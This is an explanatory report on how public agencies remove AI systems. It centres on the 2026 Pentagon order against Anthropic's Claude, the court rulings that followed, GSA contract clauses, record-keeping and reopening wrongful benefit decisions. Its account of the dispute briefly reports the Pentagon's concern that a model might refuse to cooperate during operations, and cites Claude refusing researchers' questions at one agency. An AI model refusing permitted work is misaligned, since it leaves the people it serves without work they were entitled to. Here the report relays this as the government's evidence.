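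The largest documented removal began on 27 February 2026, when President Donald Trump announced on social media that every US federal agency must "immediately cease" using technology from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He gave agencies that already used it six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

The order followed a dispute over terms of use, not over Claude's performance in government offices. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new language, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over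 Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon argued that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not dictate military operations. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Anthropic considered the two prohibited uses unsafe, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree to the request "in good conscience".

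The government went further than changing supplier. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
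| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 26 March | A district judge in California blocks the challenged measures while the case continues |
| 27 August | The same judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other law |
| Mid-October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
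| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

#### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August, on the day the six-month phase-out was due to end. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But she found that the broader measures punished the company for its public statements, and that the designation exceeded the law, which Congress wrote to deal with covert sabotage. She rejected, however, the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled for agencies that had taken no action on the ban or only temporary measures (FedScoop, 2026, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*).

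Lin also held that Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to reply, a protection that Claude did not have. A hearing can also help the agency. According to Mondaq (2026), Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, which the company could easily have corrected.

The appeals court considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the law can apply to a supplier without malicious intent; the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also found the Pentagon's concern about reliability reasonable and rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process arguments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's ability to update the model and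 to refusals the company had since resolved.

The request for a rehearing was still open in late November. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the review the law requires (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

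For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies may use it again but do not have to. About eight months after the designation, a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Its technology chief, Emil Michael, was less definite when asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

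### The next day's work

The order was easier to follow at agencies that had alternatives available. At the Treasury, roughly 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. They switched to tools from OpenAI and Google and began testing one from xAI, and a spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, already ran on several companies' models, so officials could drop Claude and keep the chatbot. NASA was piloting a chatbot at one research centre and planning one at another. Both relied on Claude, and neither had an evident substitute.

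Agencies also moved at different speeds. The federal personnel office, which was only testing Claude, stopped shortly after Trump's post. The Department of Health and Human Services switched off staff access, then said this was temporary. It told its divisions to identify what depended on Anthropic's technology but not to change anything while it waited for detailed guidance. A written order defining which products it covered would have spared the department some of this confusion.

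Some agencies may not have known everything they had to remove. FedScoop checked 20 agencies' public lists of AI uses and found Claude or Anthropic named on about half, which it thought was almost certainly an undercount. Claude did not appear on the Treasury's list. At Veterans Affairs, a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI used Claude through Amazon's cloud service. A ban on buying from Anthropic might not cover a tool like that, so agencies need every supplier to state which models its product uses.

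Contractors had to rebuild internal tools around other models and certify that they did not use Claude. After the August ruling, many had to decide whether switching back was worth rebuilding those tools again.

#### When the system decides claims

Most of the civilian uses that FedScoop described involved coding, drafting or summarising, which staff can do more slowly without AI. Replacing a system that decides claims is harder. Suppose Ana's agency handles 100,000 claims a year, or 400 each working day. If a caseworker can decide 14 claims a day, at half an hour each, the agency needs about 29 caseworkers to replace the system. With only ten, it would fall behind by 260 claims a day, and after four weeks 5,200 people would be waiting.

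A partial suspension may do less harm. If the fault causes wrongful refusals, the agency can let the system keep approving claims and have staff decide the ones it would refuse. If those are a fifth of all claims, or 80 a day, six caseworkers could handle them. Some wrongful approvals would continue, but the agency may prefer to lose money on those than to leave thousands of people without an income.

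The agency could also restore an earlier version or bring in another supplier's model. Restoring an earlier version is a quick fix if an update caused the fault, but it won't help if the fault was there from the start. A different model will make different mistakes, so it needs its own trial. The Treasury engineers could test their new tools by running the code, but a benefits agency that changed models in a week would have no equally quick way to check the new one.

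### What the contract allows

On 28 September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal procurement agency, issued a standard clause for purchases of language models. It applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October, and officials can add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause does not cover systems without a language model, such as the model that selected Ana's claim for review or the fixed rule that refused it.

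The clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* noted that the June draft had tied suspension to performance problems. The final version would therefore also cover a disagreement like the one with Anthropic. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had already dropped a proposed licence to use the supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Without that licence, a supplier's ban on a particular use may not conflict with the clause, and the same dispute could arise again.

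#### Who pays for removal

If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings, the supplier may have to pay part of the decommissioning cost, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If an agency placed a $400,000 order and removal costs $150,000, the supplier would pay at most $100,000 and the agency at least $50,000. The cap makes the risk predictable for small companies, which might otherwise not bid. The charge applies only to termination for cause, so an agency that drops a working system because of a policy change should expect to pay the whole cost.

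#### Moving the data

Suppliers must let agencies export government data in open or standard formats that other software can read, and must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service (Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)). An agency that switches can then keep its documents, questions and answers, but it may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, since wording that works well with one model can work badly with another.

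Officials who leave such terms out when they buy a system may have problems later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, describes a tool that the disaster agency FEMA used to assess damaged buildings from aerial images. FEMA could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary rights in the contract. FEMA used an existing contract to save time on another tool, which helped write disaster plans, and then could not require the supplier to test it after the award. Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, reported in February 2026 that both tools had been retired.

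#### The risk of political removal

Terms that make it easy to remove a bad system also make it easy to remove a good one for political reasons. The GSA clause reserves the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", and *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports Corynne McSherry of EFF saying it was unclear what this meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts. An agency could reduce the risk further by recording its reason and evidence each time it suspends a system, so that a court or auditor could check them.

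### When the supplier ends the service

Suppliers regularly retire old models, even when customers are satisfied with them. *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (2026), a software blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, with a retirement date of 12 May. The post says that published dates force customers to move, whereas nobody forces a company to remove its own weak features. It adds that the instructions, tests and memory of past incidents take longer to deal with than the software connection. An agency has to update all of these before the supplier retires the old model.

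Under the GSA clause, a contractor that wants to add or replace a model must give 30 days' written notice. If the developer retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the news, so the agency's time to prepare depends on how much warning the developer gives. The contractor must then use its best efforts to provide the successor model.

Access to the successor keeps the service running but does not help resolve disputes over past decisions, because an altered-case test needs the version that made the decision. If the contract does not require the supplier to keep that version available, the agency should use the notice period to run these tests on every case under appeal. It should also save the old model's answers to its fixed set of test questions so that it can compare the successor's answers with them.

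A government can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security concerns about their safeguards. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after agreeing on guardrails with the company. Such an order could cut off a foreign agency that builds a service on an American model, even if the agency and the supplier both want to continue. GOV.UK Chat has some protection because it can switch models.

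### Which records to keep

The agency should secure its records before anyone wipes the servers. To reconstruct a decision like the refusal of Ana's claim, an investigator needs the records of every step, from her form to the refusal letter, including the full instructions to any language model. A fixed rule takes up almost no space, so the agency has no good excuse for losing it. An agency that owns a trained model should keep the model file and the software needed to run it.

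The Australian standard requires agencies to keep compliance records for future audits and inquiries. An addendum on AI agents from the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to shut down each agent, decommission its memory and ensure that its tools and logs are "properly removed or repurposed". An agency that followed only the addendum might delete the record of which files an agent had opened and which emails it had sent. The standard's requirement still applies, so the agency has to archive those logs before removing them.

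The GSA clause also defaults to deletion. When a contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and any custom developments, including backups and the weights of models adapted for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidential information, but if the officer forgets to give that direction, the supplier could delete the only copy of a model that people are still challenging in court. The final version of the clause also excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the model's outputs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency that needs these records should name them in the contract and download them before the contract ends.

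Keeping everything forever would also be dangerous, because old claim files contain health and income details that thieves or curious staff could misuse. The agency can move these files to an archive that only appeals staff and auditors may open, and set a deletion date after the last deadline for appeals. When Health and Human Services disabled Claude, the department told staff that it would preserve their user history.

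### Reopening past decisions

The Australian standard has no step for correcting decisions that a faulty system has already made. It suggests a retrospective review of the system's performance to help future projects. Switching off the rule that refused Ana's claim would protect future claimants, but the claims it refused last year would stay refused.

Whether to reopen decisions depends on why the agency removed the system. Anthropic's terms of use, for example, gave the Treasury no reason to doubt code Treasury engineers had already written with Claude. If an agency removes a system because it made errors, it should assume some past decisions are wrong and look for them. While it checks, it should stop collecting debts based on those decisions. Australia's government had to refund Robodebt payments years after it took them.

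When a system applies a fixed rule, the agency can often list the affected people by computer. Suppose that 3% of the 100,000 claims come from people on four-weekly pay. Each of them has two paydays in one month of the year, so if claims arrive evenly over the year, the rule will have counted two paydays in about 250 of these claims. Some of those claimants will have been under the limit even with both paydays counted. At an hour per case, one caseworker could check all 250 in about 36 working days.

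Errors by a trained model or a language model are harder to find because no single condition connects them. Re-deciding all 20,000 of a year's refusals would take 20,000 hours at the same rate. The agency could instead run the old files through a corrected system and have staff re-decide the cases where the result changes. If it changes in 2,500 cases, staff should also check a random 500 of the other 17,500, since both systems may have made the same mistake. Ten wrongful refusals among the 500 would suggest about 350 among the 17,500. The agency would then have to decide whether to search for the rest.

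Asking people to request a review costs less but, like appeals, misses many of those affected. An agency that can identify the affected claimants should correct their cases without waiting for a request.

This kind of repair cannot undo some harm. If a model unfairly selected people for inspection, a debt that staff established from payslips may still be correct, but the person went through an inspection that others did not face. People who never applied because a chatbot misinformed them have no claim to reopen. The agency can publish the wrong answer alongside the right one and accept late applications from anyone who relied on the wrong answer.

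### Whom to tell

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies to tell employees, partners and users when a system will close, why, and what to expect. A claimant who never used the software might not count as a user, so an agency should name claimants separately in its plan. A useful letter to claimants would state which decision the system affected, what was wrong with it, whether the agency is already correcting it and how to object. The agency should send the letter by post if it has any doubt that a claimant will see a message in their online account, since many of the people Michigan accused of fraud never saw the questionnaires it had sent to their online accounts.

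Tribunals with pending cases need to know about the fault because they may be about to rely on the same calculation. Other public bodies that received the system's results need to know too. If the agency has passed a false debt to a collection office, correcting its own database will not stop that office from sending letters demanding payment.

Other agencies that might buy a similar system also need to know. Veterans Affairs abandoned SoKAT, a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, in January 2023, before it had gone into full use. Officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO found that nobody wrote down the lessons, even though the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA staff told their supplier that the damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish between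 types of dwelling, but they too kept no record of this for colleagues using the same contract.

None of the four agencies that GAO examined required officials to record such lessons. All four agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.
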